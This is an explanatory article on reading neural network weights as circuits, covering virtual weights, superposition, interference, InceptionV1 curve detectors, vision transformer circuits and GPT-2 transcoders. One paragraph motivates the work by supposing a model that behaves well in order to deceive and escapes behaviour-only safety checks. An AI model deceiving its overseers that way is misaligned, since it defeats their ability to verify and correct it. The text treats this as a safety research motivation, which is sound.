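# Can the weights between features in a neural network be read as circuits?

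## Features, circuits and the weights between them

A neural network is a program made of numbers, often billions of them. Engineers choose its architecture and training procedure, but training sets the numbers, so nobody writes down what each one is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work this out after training. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the task to turning a compiled program back into source code that people can read.

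A neural network's weights are the fixed numbers that set how strongly one part acts on another. They are the closest thing a network has to source code, which holds for every input. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes reading a network through its weights as an "ambitious hope" of the field. Whether the hope is realistic depends on which parts one chooses to connect and what the resulting table of weights looks like.

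### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

A neuron holds one number, its activation. To compute it, the network multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and sets a negative one to zero. The weights from one layer of neurons to the next form a matrix with one entry for each pair of neurons. A stack of such layers is a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. In a plain MLP, a reader can see how one neuron directly affects another in the next layer by looking up their entry in the matrix.

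Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, passes the vectors through a series of layers, and ends with a score, or logit, for every token that might come next. The layers alternate between attention layers, which move information from one token position to another, and MLP layers, which work on each position separately. Each layer reads from a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream, and adds its result back to that vector rather than passing it directly to the next layer. At any depth, then, the residual stream is the sum of the token's original vector and everything that earlier layers have added.

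Because the stream is a plain sum, a layer can act directly on any later layer. The stream also has few dimensions relative to the number of neurons that communicate through it. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculated that at layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers have a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the later layers, which might need to read what the earlier ones wrote.

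### Features and how researchers find them

Weights are hard to read neuron by neuron because neurons in language models seem rarely to stand for just one thing. Many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in the network's activity that each stand for one recognisable property of the input or output. A direction is a fixed mixture of neurons or dimensions. In a classic example from word vectors, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. If feature *i* has the value xᵢ and the direction wᵢ, the layer's activity is the sum x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ and so on.

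A space has room for only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. Superposition means storing more features than that, so their directions overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks on artificial data with features they had chosen, and found that superposition appears when the features are sparse, meaning each is zero on most inputs. Overlapping features interfere little with each other if they are rarely active together. On this view, a trained network is a noisy approximation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron. Polysemantic neurons are consistent with this view but do not prove it. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that rotating perpendicular feature directions away from the neurons' axes can also produce such neurons, without superposition.

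Researchers usually find feature directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to reconstruct one layer's activity from a few active features. Each SAE feature has an encoder vector, which is the pattern that activates it, and a decoder vector, which is the pattern it adds to the reconstruction. A transcoder's features also have these two vectors, but it is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. It can therefore stand in for a step of the network's computation, while an SAE describes the network's state at one point.

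A layer of nonlinear neurons separates the SAE features on the two sides of an MLP, so no single number gives the effect of one feature on another. A transcoder replaces the MLP and puts the nonlinearity inside each feature, so what passes from one feature to another is linear. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach with the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

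These tools are approximations. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model with their largest CLT for it, the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of the test prompts, though the test was hard because they had left out the easy prompts. Shi and colleagues also warn that the network may not use a feature even if people can describe it well. They cite experiments in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

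### The virtual weight, and the attribution graph

Take a source feature *s* and a target feature *t* in a later layer. Write d for the decoder vector of *s* and e for the encoder vector of *t*. When *s* is active with strength a, it adds a × d to the residual stream. To work out the input of *t*, the transcoder takes the inner product of the stream with e, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Since the stream is a sum, the part of this input that comes directly from *s* is a × (d · e). The strength a changes from prompt to prompt, and the other factor never does. That factor is the virtual weight:

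V(s → t) = d · e

An active *s* pushes *t* up if the value is positive and down if it is negative. The value is zero only if the two vectors are perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues introduced virtual weights between whole layers in the 2021 framework, as the product of one layer's output matrix and a later layer's input matrix. The formula above is the same calculation for one pair of features, though for a CLT one first adds up several decoder vectors. The formula covers only the direct route between features. Features also influence each other through attention, and the strength of that route depends on the attention pattern for a given prompt. Many transformers also rescale the stream before each layer by a factor that varies with the input.

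A virtual weight is global, meaning it is the same for all inputs. An attribution graph shows which features influenced which on one prompt. In the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, an edge's strength is the source feature's activation multiplied by the connection weight, with the attention patterns held fixed at their values for that prompt. One example is "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the 18-layer model completes with "basketball" at 65% confidence. The graph has two main paths. One runs from the words "plays" and "sport" to features that raise the scores of sports in general. The other runs from features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities to basketball features, which raise the score of "basketball" and lower that of "football".

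A feature that is inactive on the prompt has an activation of zero, so all the edges leaving it are zero and it drops out of the graph. This removes almost all features, since the largest CLT for this model has 10 million, of which about 88 are active on an average token. The graph is readable largely because of this, although Ameisen and colleagues still have to prune it heavily. However, the graph describes only one prompt. Other prompts activate other features, whose connections already exist in the model but don't appear in this graph.

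### Three features in two dimensions

A example small enough to work by hand shows what goes wrong when one reads the whole table of virtual weights. A network receives the values of three features, A, B and C, compresses them into two dimensions, and must then reconstruct them. This is the smallest interesting version of the networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If x is the vector of feature values and W is the matrix whose columns are the three feature directions, the output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), and the bias b can be zero here. Elhage and colleagues note that when the three features are equally important and equally sparse, the best layout is an equilateral triangle, with the directions 120 degrees apart.

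Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note, suggested reading such a network as a circuit. Each feature should connect to its own copy and to nothing else, and WᵀW is the table of virtual weights that the network has in fact. The intended table has 1 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else. But the inner product of two vectors of length one at 120 degrees is −0.5, so the actual table is this:

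| From | to copy of A | to copy of B | to copy of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Suppose that only A is active, with the value 1. The three totals are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the output is exactly right. If A and B are both 1, the copy of A receives 1 from A and −0.5 from B, for a total of 0.5. The copy of B also totals 0.5, while C totals −1 and stays at zero, so both active features come out at half their value. If A is 1 and B is only 0.4, B's total is 0.4 − 0.5, which is negative, so its output is zero. If all three are 1, the directions cancel and every output is zero.

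Training would settle on such a layout because it gives a smaller error when features are rarely active. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others. Two or more are then active together on only about 0.7% of inputs, and the triangle's squared error, averaged over all inputs, is about 0.004. The obvious alternative, giving A and B a dimension each and always guessing the average value for C, has an error of about 0.048, twelve times as much. The triangle has the smaller error until the features are each active on a third of inputs.

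The six entries of −0.5 are interference weights. Turner, Wu and Batson define these as linear interactions that run through the narrow residual stream between interpretable components and are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. The entry from A to B is irrelevant when A is active alone, because the ReLU removes its effect, and harmful when A and B are active together. No arrangement of three directions in a plane avoids such entries.

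The interference is easy to identify here because the task is known in advance. Someone who saw only the table might well conclude, wrongly, that A and B suppress each other. That reading would be reasonable, since real circuits do contain suppression (for example, the basketball features lower "football"). In a trained language model, we don't know in advance which weights are interference, and we can't tell from their values alone.

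### Why a global reading is worth the trouble

Attribution graphs avoid much of this difficulty, which Olah and colleagues give as their main reason for working on them. The weights are still of interest because they apply to every input, while each graph covers only one prompt. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) writes that a safety claim such as "a model will never lie" is about all inputs, including ones unlike anything in the training data, whereas machine learning is normally concerned with averages over a known distribution. Testing more prompts or drawing more graphs enlarges the sample but still does not cover every input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly object in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that safety measures that look only at behaviour are not robust to a model that behaves well in order to deceive.

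A complete list of features would not be enough either. Elhage and colleagues expect that a model which represents the world will also need to represent deception, so finding a deception feature proves little. They suggest it would be more useful to claim that no such feature takes part in certain circuits. Because that claim is about connections, establishing it for all inputs would require the weights. Olah himself calls the whole idea vague and highly speculative.

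Interference weights that don't matter on the training data can still affect what a model does on other inputs. If A and B never occur together in the training data, deleting the −0.5 weight between them simplifies the diagram without making it less accurate on that data. But the deleted weight would matter on an unusual input that activates both. Olah and colleagues think alignment researchers can probably ignore most interference weights, because these weights don help the model at its task, though they are not fully convinced. They also mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make the network fail. If that is right, a diagram without these weights could be least accurate on unfamiliar inputs, which are the ones researchers wanted it for.

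### Three tests for a circuit

From here on, "circuit" means a set of features or neurons, together with the connections among them, that carries out an identifiable computation. The same three questions apply to each of the nine cases that follow.

Density, the share of weights that are kept or nonzero, is the usual measure of whether the connections are few. A low density can still leave many connections, since one percent of the weight table for ten thousand features is a million entries.

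Researchers mostly judge whether the weights make sense to a person by looking at the inputs that activate each feature and asking whether they would expect two such features to be linked in that way. This judgement is partly subjective, and the table of −0.5s shows how easy it is to come up with a plausible explanation.

A faithful circuit works the way the original network works, which is a stronger requirement than producing the same outputs. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the difference. For each prompt, they added correction terms to their replacement model that made its outputs match the original's exactly. When they disturbed both models in the same way, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would be perfect agreement), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

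A graph that is easier to read can be less faithful to the model. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, one per layer, produced a graph with a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) collapsed all of them into features at layer 1. The CLT graph is shorter and much easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it is less faithful if the original model does work through such a chain.

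## Curve detectors in an image classifier: weights read neuron by neuron

The hope of reading a network's weights comes largely from work on image classifiers in 2020 and 2021. A group based mostly at OpenAI studied InceptionV1, a network published by Google researchers in 2014 that sorts photographs into ImageNet categories. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims that they called speculative: features are the basic units of such networks, weights join features into circuits, and people can study both rigorously. They had expected the weights to be a mess, but reported that one could "literally read meaningful algorithms off of the weights". The features were mostly single neurons, so the group could look up many connections directly, without first training a second network to find feature directions.

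### A weight as a small picture

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network. It applies each neuron at every position in the image, always with the same weights, and at each position the neuron reads only a small window of the layer below, for example five positions by five. The connection from one neuron to another is then a grid of 25 numbers, one for each place in the window. If aᵢ is the activation of an earlier neuron *i* and bⱼ is the bias of a later neuron *j*, the input of *j* at position (x, y) is:

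inputⱼ(x, y) = bⱼ + Σ W(Δx, Δy, i, j) × aᵢ(x + Δx, y + Δy)

The sum runs over all earlier neurons *i* and all offsets (Δx, Δy) in the window. For a given *i* and *j*, the weights form a grid that one can draw as a small picture, with one colour for positive weights and another for negative ones. Activity of *i* at a given offset excites *j* if the weight there is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

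The main example is a family of ten curve detectors in mixed3b, an early layer. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, in its own range of orientations. Their input comes mainly from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. The weights from a simpler curve detector to a mixed3b detector of the same orientation are positive along an arc in the shape of the curve, and zero or slightly negative around it, so short pieces of curve excite the mixed3b neuron when they lie along the arc, each tangent to it. The weights from a simpler detector of the opposite orientation are negative all along the arc. Lines just beside the tangent and parallel to it also seem to inhibit the neuron weakly, which would stop it from responding to repeating textures such as stripes.

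If the two detectors differ slightly in orientation, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the arc where the detectors agree better. For a detector with another orientation, the whole picture of the weights is rotated. Olah and colleagues call a circuit with this symmetry equivariant. Because of this symmetry, one description covers all ten neurons.

Many of the neurons receive their input through a narrow intermediate layer, which InceptionV1 uses to reduce the computation in its large convolutions. For these neurons, the published grids show the product of the weights on both sides of that layer, ignoring the ReLU between them, so they are not quite the raw weights.

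### Writing the weights by hand

This reading depends on the neurons being curve detectors, which the group spent months checking. For *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly one of the neurons had responded to them. The strongest responses were to clear curves in the expected orientation. Weak responses were much more common, and the images that produced them were harder to label. Weighted by response strength, images labelled as curves or imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's average output. Many of the other images contained faint curves that the labelling had missed. Simple drawings of curves raised the neuron's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average.

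Someone who has understood an algorithm from its weights should be able to reimplement it. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tried to do this by writing a small program to set the weights of an empty network. The program set around 50,000 parameters across five layers, building from edge filters to simple lines, then to lines and early curves, and finally to curve detectors. Whoever wrote the program did not consult the original weights. The group then tested the handwritten and trained curve detectors on drawn curves, and both responded approximately the same way across a range of radii and orientations.

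Working handmade detectors are better evidence than a plausible story about a picture, because a wrong story would be unlikely to produce them. They show that the algorithm is enough to respond to curves in roughly the same way, but not that the original network's other weights do nothing. The handmade detectors were less robust to colour and texture than the natural ones, which largely ignore both. Olah and colleagues also mention many smaller weights into the curve detectors whose role they did not understand, and these could provide some of the robustness that the handmade detectors lack.

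### Too many channels, and no names

Most of the network was harder to read than this. The layer below mixed3b has 256 channels, each a different neuron that the network applies at every position. A single neuron with a five-by-five window therefore has 6,400 incoming weights, which can be drawn as 256 small pictures. A picture is of little use to readers until they know what the neurons at both ends respond to. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compare finding out what neurons respond to with naming the values that a compiled program stores.

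Voss and colleagues labelled each neuron with a feature visualisation, an image optimised to make the neuron fire as strongly as possible. Placing these images at each end of a connection shows, for example, that a given grid of weights runs from an early curve detector to a full one. Of the 256 grids, they generally looked at those with the largest weights. They acknowledge that this leaves out a long tail of small weights, and that they don't know how much those weights matter. They showed that the connections they chose made sense, but this doesn't show that a neuron has only a few connections that matter.

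### Expanded weights

Sometimes the connection of interest runs through an intermediate layer. For these cases, Voss and colleagues compute expanded weights by multiplying the weight matrices along the way and either ignoring the nonlinear steps or replacing them with the closest linear ones. A virtual weight between transcoder features is calculated similarly, but there is no nonlinearity to ignore. One use of expanded weights is to skip the narrow intermediate layers, whose neurons often have several meanings because so much information passes through so few of them.

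Expanding the weights can also reveal a simpler pattern. One neuron in mixed3b takes its strongest inputs from five neurons that distinguish black and white from colour. Expanding one more layer back shows that these inputs together make the neuron respond when the centre of its window has no colour.

Ignoring the nonlinearity can also hide a real effect. InceptionV1 has high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side of their window and smooth texture on the other. Boundary detectors, which help find the edges of objects, combine detectors of both orientations. Suppose a neuron *h* for fine detail excites detector P with weight 1 and inhibits the opposite detector Q with weight −1, and the boundary detector adds P and Q. The expanded weight from *h* is 1 − 1 = 0. But if nothing else is active and *h* has the value 1, P fires at 1 while the ReLU holds Q at zero, so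 *h* raises the boundary detector's input by 1. If other neurons are already driving Q up by 1 and P down by 1, *h* brings the inputs to both detectors to zero, and the boundary detector's input falls from 1 to 0. So *h* can excite or inhibit the boundary detector, depending on which other neurons are active, even though its expanded weight is zero.

Voss and colleagues found this cancellation in a real boundary detector. They suggest either computing the connection for one image or finding the largest possible excitation between the two neurons. The result of the first method applies only to that image, just as an attribution graph applies only to one prompt.

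### Fewer pictures: factors and families

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) reduces the number of pictures by approximating a large table of numbers as the product of two much narrower ones. One lists a few groups of input neurons, and the other gives where and how strongly each group acts on each later neuron. Ordinary NMF requires every entry in both tables to be zero or positive, so the groups cannot cancel each other. Because weights can be negative, Voss and colleagues recommend a one-sided version, which keeps this requirement for only one of the tables.

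Factoring the weights works well on the high-low frequency detectors. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, another article in the group's series, notes that most of the incoming weights of one such neuron fall into two kinds, with excitation and inhibition on opposite sides. When Voss and colleagues factored the incoming weights of six of these detectors together, two groups of neurons, one for fine detail and one for smooth texture, explained much of what the detectors do. The six detectors differ mainly in how they arrange the two groups in space.

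When applied to a boundary detector, the basic method puts high-low detectors of both directions into a single group, which is as hard to interpret as a neuron with several meanings. The groups also no longer match the units to which the network applies its ReLU. Each neuron's weights produce a separate set of groups, so the groups must be converted back into neurons to form a diagram of the whole network.

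Sorting neurons into families avoids these problems because it leaves the neurons unchanged. A family is a set of neurons in one layer that detect variations of the same thing. The many grids between the early curve detectors and the full ones all follow the single rule about orientation given above. The same approach works deeper in the network. Over three layers, InceptionV1 has one pathway for dog heads facing left and a mirrored one for heads facing right. The two pathways inhibit each other and then both excite neurons that respond to heads facing either way. When the group removed the right-facing head-and-neck detector, the network misclassified animals that faced right, as one would expect from reading the circuit.

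### The car detector

Factors and families make the weights between neurons easier to survey, but only if those neurons have a clear meaning. Layer mixed4c, in the middle of InceptionV1, has a neuron that responds to cars. Its incoming weights are easy to read: car-window detectors excite it in the upper part of the grid, and wheel detectors excite it in the lower part. Olah and colleagues found that the next layer, rather than having its own car neuron, spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly seem to detect dogs.

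The network had already separated cars from other things, so it could tell cars and dogs apart before it mixed them. Olah and colleagues attribute the mixing to superposition, which does little harm here as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

Because features share neurons, a single weight no longer has one meaning. A positive weight from one of these neurons to a later one might carry information about dogs, cars, or both. If the later neuron also has several meanings, there are more combinations to consider. Olah and colleagues point out that a weight between two neurons with five meanings each amounts to 25 connections that one cannot consider separately. Looking only at the largest weights does not help, since a feature spread over many neurons may depend on many modest weights acting together.

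The group's definition of a circuit already allowed a node to be a mixture of neurons. The connection between two mixtures n₁ and n₂ is n₁Wn₂ᵀ, where W is the matrix of weights between the layers. If the mixtures for "car" in one layer and the next are known, this formula gives a single weight between them. In 2020 the group could only hope for a method that would "unfold" the shared neurons into pure features, or for a way to train networks without them.

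### Why curves were a favourable case

Curve detectors avoid nearly all of these problems. They are only a few layers from the pixels, so researchers can trace every chain of neurons back to the image. Researchers can also draw as many test curves as they like and vary one property at a time, which is much harder with dog heads. *Curve Detectors* also found no sign of an important second meaning in these neurons. Even so, the group spent months on this family of neurons after expecting to need a week, though they say the basics of a neuron family are usually clear at a glance.

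Some of the detectors' behavior remained unexplained. They respond to small lines perpendicular to the curve, and *Curve Detectors* offers several possible reasons, including the spokes of wheels, fur, and a side effect of how the circuit is built. Tiny changes to a drawn curve can also shift their response by several standard deviations. The ten neurons leave two large gaps in the orientations they cover, which other neurons that respond to curves in two orientations help to fill.

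*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to the network's early layers and found additional curve detectors that fill gaps between the known neurons. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) treats the neurons and the SAE features as fragments of one continuous ring of orientations. In its method, each feature is a small block of several dimensions, and a single block stays active across all orientations and reconstructs the whole ring. If this is right, the number of curve detectors and the number of connections between them depend on the method. The rule about similar and opposing orientations would still hold, since it describes how positions on one ring affect positions on another.

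### Learned features in vision transformers

Vision transformers, which process an image as a few hundred square patches, are harder to read neuron by neuron than convolutional networks because more of their neurons have several meanings. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) therefore trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer of three vision transformers: a standard ViT, CLIP and DINOv2. They labelled 6,600 of the resulting features by hand. In blind ratings, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field judged the features easier to interpret than the neurons.

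The residual replacement model is a diagram with these features as its nodes. Its edges are estimated effects, not weights. For a given image, Kim and colleagues estimate how much one feature affects the score of the correct class through a feature in the next layer. They multiply gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a small change, by how far the feature's activation is from its usual value. They average over the patches and do not represent attention separately. To draw the circuit, they start from the most important features in the last layer and work backwards, keeping the features at each layer that most strongly affect those already chosen.

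They compared circuits made of features with circuits made of neurons on 1,500 ImageNet images. Keeping only the circuit and fixing everything else at its typical value, they measured how much of the class score remained, averaged over circuits of different sizes:

| Model | Neuron circuits | Feature circuits |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | 61.4% | 94.1% |
| DINOv2 | 42.8% | 85.1% |
| CLIP | 32.4% | 82.3% |

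Kim and colleagues call this measure faithfulness, but it measures only the output. To test the inner workings, they separately removed a circuit's features at one layer and measured how much the activity of its features in later layers fell. In ViT the average fall was 54.5%, compared with 35.6% for features chosen at random. The diagrams thus capture real influences between features, though much of the later activity seems to come through paths they leave out.

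One feature in ViT also responds to curves, specifically the upper half of a curve. Its circuit runs from colour contrasts to a line detector, then to a simpler curve detector, and then to the feature itself. This is close to the order in InceptionV1, despite the very different architecture. The diagrams can also be used to find and remove misleading features. For an image of a freight car, the circuit included a graffiti feature, because freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti on them. Across seven classes with such accidental associations, Kim and colleagues removed the misleading feature found in a single image. The model then became better at distinguishing real members of the class from images with only the misleading cue. Its score on this task rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect, while overall accuracy went from 0.849 to 0.848.

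These circuits cover more of the network than the curve pictures of 2020 and have clearer nodes, but they explain less about each connection. The edge from a line feature to a curve feature measures how strongly the line feature influences the curve feature in one image. It doesn't show where the lines must be for the curve feature to respond, or which attention and MLP weights produce the effect.

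## Transcoders in GPT-2: weights between learned features

Kim and colleagues had to estimate their connections image by image, partly because a layer of MLP neurons lies between one set of SAE features and the next. Language models present the same obstacle. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda avoided it in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), which studied GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019. Researchers have since moved on to larger models and to cross-layer transcoders, but later work on the weights between features still starts from the formula in this 2024 paper.

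### Why SAE features have no fixed weight across an MLP

Let *s* and *r* be SAE features before an MLP, and *t* an SAE feature after it. Suppose the MLP has a single neuron with the activation ReLU(s + r − 1), and *t* always equals that activation. Raising *s* from 0 to 1 raises *t* from 0 to 1 when *r* is 1, but leaves *t* at 0 when *r* is 0, so the effect of *s* on *t* depends on *r*. A real SAE feature usually depends on many neurons, each of which switches on at its own point.

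By the chain rule, a small change in *s* changes *t* at the rate ∂t/∂y × ∂y/∂s, where y is the MLP's activity. The factor ∂y/∂s depends on which neurons are active, so it differs from input to input. Researchers can measure the effect on one text, but they learn little from this about other texts. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a feature after the MLP. One text cannot show whether English surnames would activate the later feature too, or whether the Polish feature sometimes has no effect on it. Averaging over many texts hides how much the connection matters in any one of them.

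A transcoder is trained to minimise the squared difference between its output and the MLP's, plus a penalty on the sum of its feature activations that keeps most of them at zero. For GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues trained one transcoder per layer, each with 24,576 features, on 60 million tokens of web text. In the small example above, a transcoder could learn a feature whose activation is ReLU(s + r − 1). The weights from *s* and *r* into that feature are both 1 on every input. The effect of *s* still depends on *r*, but only because the feature applies its ReLU after adding up its inputs, as an ordinary neuron does.

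For a feature *i* in one layer's transcoder and a feature *j* in a later one, at the same token, this gives:

contribution of *i* to *j* = zᵢ(x) × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Here zᵢ(x) is the activation of *i* on the input x, dᵢ is its decoder vector and eⱼ is the encoder vector of *j*. Dunefsky and colleagues call zᵢ(x) the input-dependent term and dᵢ · eⱼ the input-invariant term. The input-invariant term is the virtual weight.

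The formula assumes that the transcoder approximates the MLP well and that *j* is active, so its ReLU can be ignored. Dunefsky and colleagues also treat the rescaling of the stream before each layer as multiplication by a constant, which they estimate from the activations.

A feature can also act on a later token through an attention head. The contribution then has an extra input-dependent factor, the attention score between the two tokens, and the input-invariant part becomes (W dᵢ) · eⱼ, where W is the fixed matrix that the head applies to the vectors it moves. This product describes what the head would carry from one feature to another, but it does not explain why the head attends to a particular token, because the method takes the attention scores as given.

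### Reading a feature from the vocabulary

The first vector in the residual stream is the token's embedding. Replacing dᵢ with this embedding in the virtual weight gives the token's direct effect on feature *j*. Dunefsky and colleagues calculate this effect, without using example text, for each of the more than 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary and call the resulting list a de-embedding. For one feature in the first layer, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to Eastern European surnames.

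Features in the first layer often respond to single tokens, so their de-embeddings tend to be easy to read. One can follow a later feature's strongest virtual weights back to the first layer and read the de-embeddings there.

To test this kind of reading, Dunefsky and colleagues ran nine blind case studies. They picked features at random from the ninth layer and tried to work out what each responds to without seeing any text that activates it. They could use de-embeddings and virtual weights, and could trace contributions on strongly activating texts with the tokens hidden. Because the first layer's active features nearly reveal the tokens, seven of the nine studies also prohibited looking at those features.

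In one study, the team pieced together the pattern of an opening bracket, a surname, a year and a semicolon. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in academic citations, and the texts that activated it most strongly confirmed this. By their own grading, five of the nine guesses succeeded, two mostly succeeded and two failed. One success was a prediction that a feature would be largely uninterpretable. In one failure, they guessed that a feature responds to biology as a field of study, but it also responds to chemistry, psychology and economics. The other failure involved a feature that depends heavily on context. They guessed that it responds to phrases like "with a total estimated", which fitted many of its strongest activations but not the weaker ones.

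Errors in the transcoders can distort the reading, as one partial success shows. The team guessed that a feature responds to past-tense synonyms of "to catch", but it responds only to forms of "caught", mainly the participle. Its activation was 19.97 on "He was caught" and 0.81 on "He caught the ball". When transcoders replaced all the earlier MLPs, the activations were 16.45 and 9.00. The replacement lost much of the distinction between the two sentences, so someone reading its weights would probably miss that distinction too.

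### The greater-than circuit

Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small tends to continue with a two-digit number above 37. Hanna and colleagues had traced this behaviour through the model's neurons and found that the MLP in layer 10 is important to it. Dunefsky and colleagues repeated the analysis with transcoders on all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17".

The team selected the layer-10 features whose activation varied most across the prompts. On individual prompts, these features received their main input from first-layer features for two-digit numbers, through one attention head in layer 9. The input-invariant weights through this head also led back to two-digit numbers. Only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers, so this is unlikely to be chance. The three most variable features respond to start years in certain ranges, raising the scores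 of later years and lowering those of earlier ones. However, the team did not find the circuit from the weights alone, because they chose the features by their activity on the 100 prompts and took the attention head from a traced prompt.

Dunefsky and colleagues next compared features with neurons. They kept only the *k* most variable units of layer 10, set the rest to zero, and measured the probability that the model gave to later years minus the probability it gave to other years. With fewer than 24 units, the transcoder features did better than the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply, apparently because it raises the scores of all years about equally. Removing it helped, but even the complete transcoder did not match the original MLP. A handful of features recovered most of the behaviour, so the circuit is small and readable, but it only approximates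 what the MLP does.

### Describing thousands of features from their weights

A few case studies cannot show how many of a transcoder's features can be read this way. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain et al., 2025) automated the reading with a method called WeightLens and applied it to existing transcoders for GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. WeightLens describes features without a dataset or a second language model.

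WeightLens rests on the assumption that a connection is meaningful only if it is far stronger than the others. For each feature, it calculates the de-embedding and keeps tokens whose score is at least 4 standard deviations above the average in GPT-2, or 4.5 in the other two models. It then finds earlier features whose virtual weights to this feature are outliers by 3 standard deviations, and adds the tokens from their descriptions to the list. It works from the first layer to the last, so each feature can inherit descriptions from earlier ones. Finally, it runs the model on each candidate token alone and discards the token if the feature stays inactive.

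This last check matters because the threshold is low. If the weights from a layer of 16,384 features were normally distributed noise, about 22 of them would exceed the average by 3 standard deviations. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found such spurious connections in Gemma. For example, one feature responds to insects that live on plants, but its strongest incoming weights include one from a feature for questions and FAQ pages. The check removes such candidates by running the model, so the weights alone are not enough to distinguish real connections from false ones.

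WeightLens produced a validated description for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama. To assess the descriptions, Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared them with two sets that language models had written after seeing texts that activate each feature: those on the website Neuronpedia, and those from a method called MaxAct\*. They used four scores, where higher is better:

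- Clarity is high if texts that a language model writes from the description activate the feature strongly.
- Responsiveness is high if natural texts that fit the description activate the feature more than random texts do.
- Purity is high if the feature is active only on texts that fit the description.
- Effect on output, which they call faithfulness, is high if strengthening or removing the feature changes how often the described concept appears in the model's output.

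These are the averages over the ten layers of Gemma-2-2B for which they give scores:

| Descriptions | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeightLens | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Neuronpedia | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| MaxAct\* | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.04 |

The tokens that WeightLens finds do activate the feature, which explains the high clarity. The lower purity means the feature is also active on texts the description doesn't cover. For example, one feature responds to Python code that uses the plotting library matplotlib. WeightLens described it with the word "receptor", which does activate it. The feature also has a strong incoming weight from a feature for "plots" and "plotted", but those words don't activate it in isolation, so the check removed the more informative half of the description. The effect on output is very low for all three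 methods. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute this to redundancy in the model, since changing a single transcoder feature rarely has much effect.

De-embeddings are also less reliable in Gemma than in GPT-2. A feature in layer 20 responds to the word "all", but the top tokens in its de-embedding are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. The virtual weights are more informative for this feature. One of the strongest comes from a layer-18 feature whose top tokens are "All", "all" and "ALL", and the same connection appears in an attribution graph for the prompt "The team completed all".

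Most of the features that WeightLens cannot describe depend on context. They are especially common in the middle layers of Gemma. In layer 12, only about six features are active per token, yet few of them have a validated description. Activation-based descriptions also score worse on the features that WeightLens cannot handle, so the difficulty isn't limited to weight-based descriptions. To describe these features, Golimblevskaia and colleagues built a companion method, CircuitLens, which uses example texts. It identifies which earlier tokens contributed to an activation through attention, hides the others, groups the examples by the features and heads that contributed, and asks a language model to describe each group. One layer-12 feature had seemed to respond to unrelated nouns. Hiding the other words showed that it responds to things the text had already mentioned or marked with words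 like "the", "this" or "former".

### Circuits made of neurons

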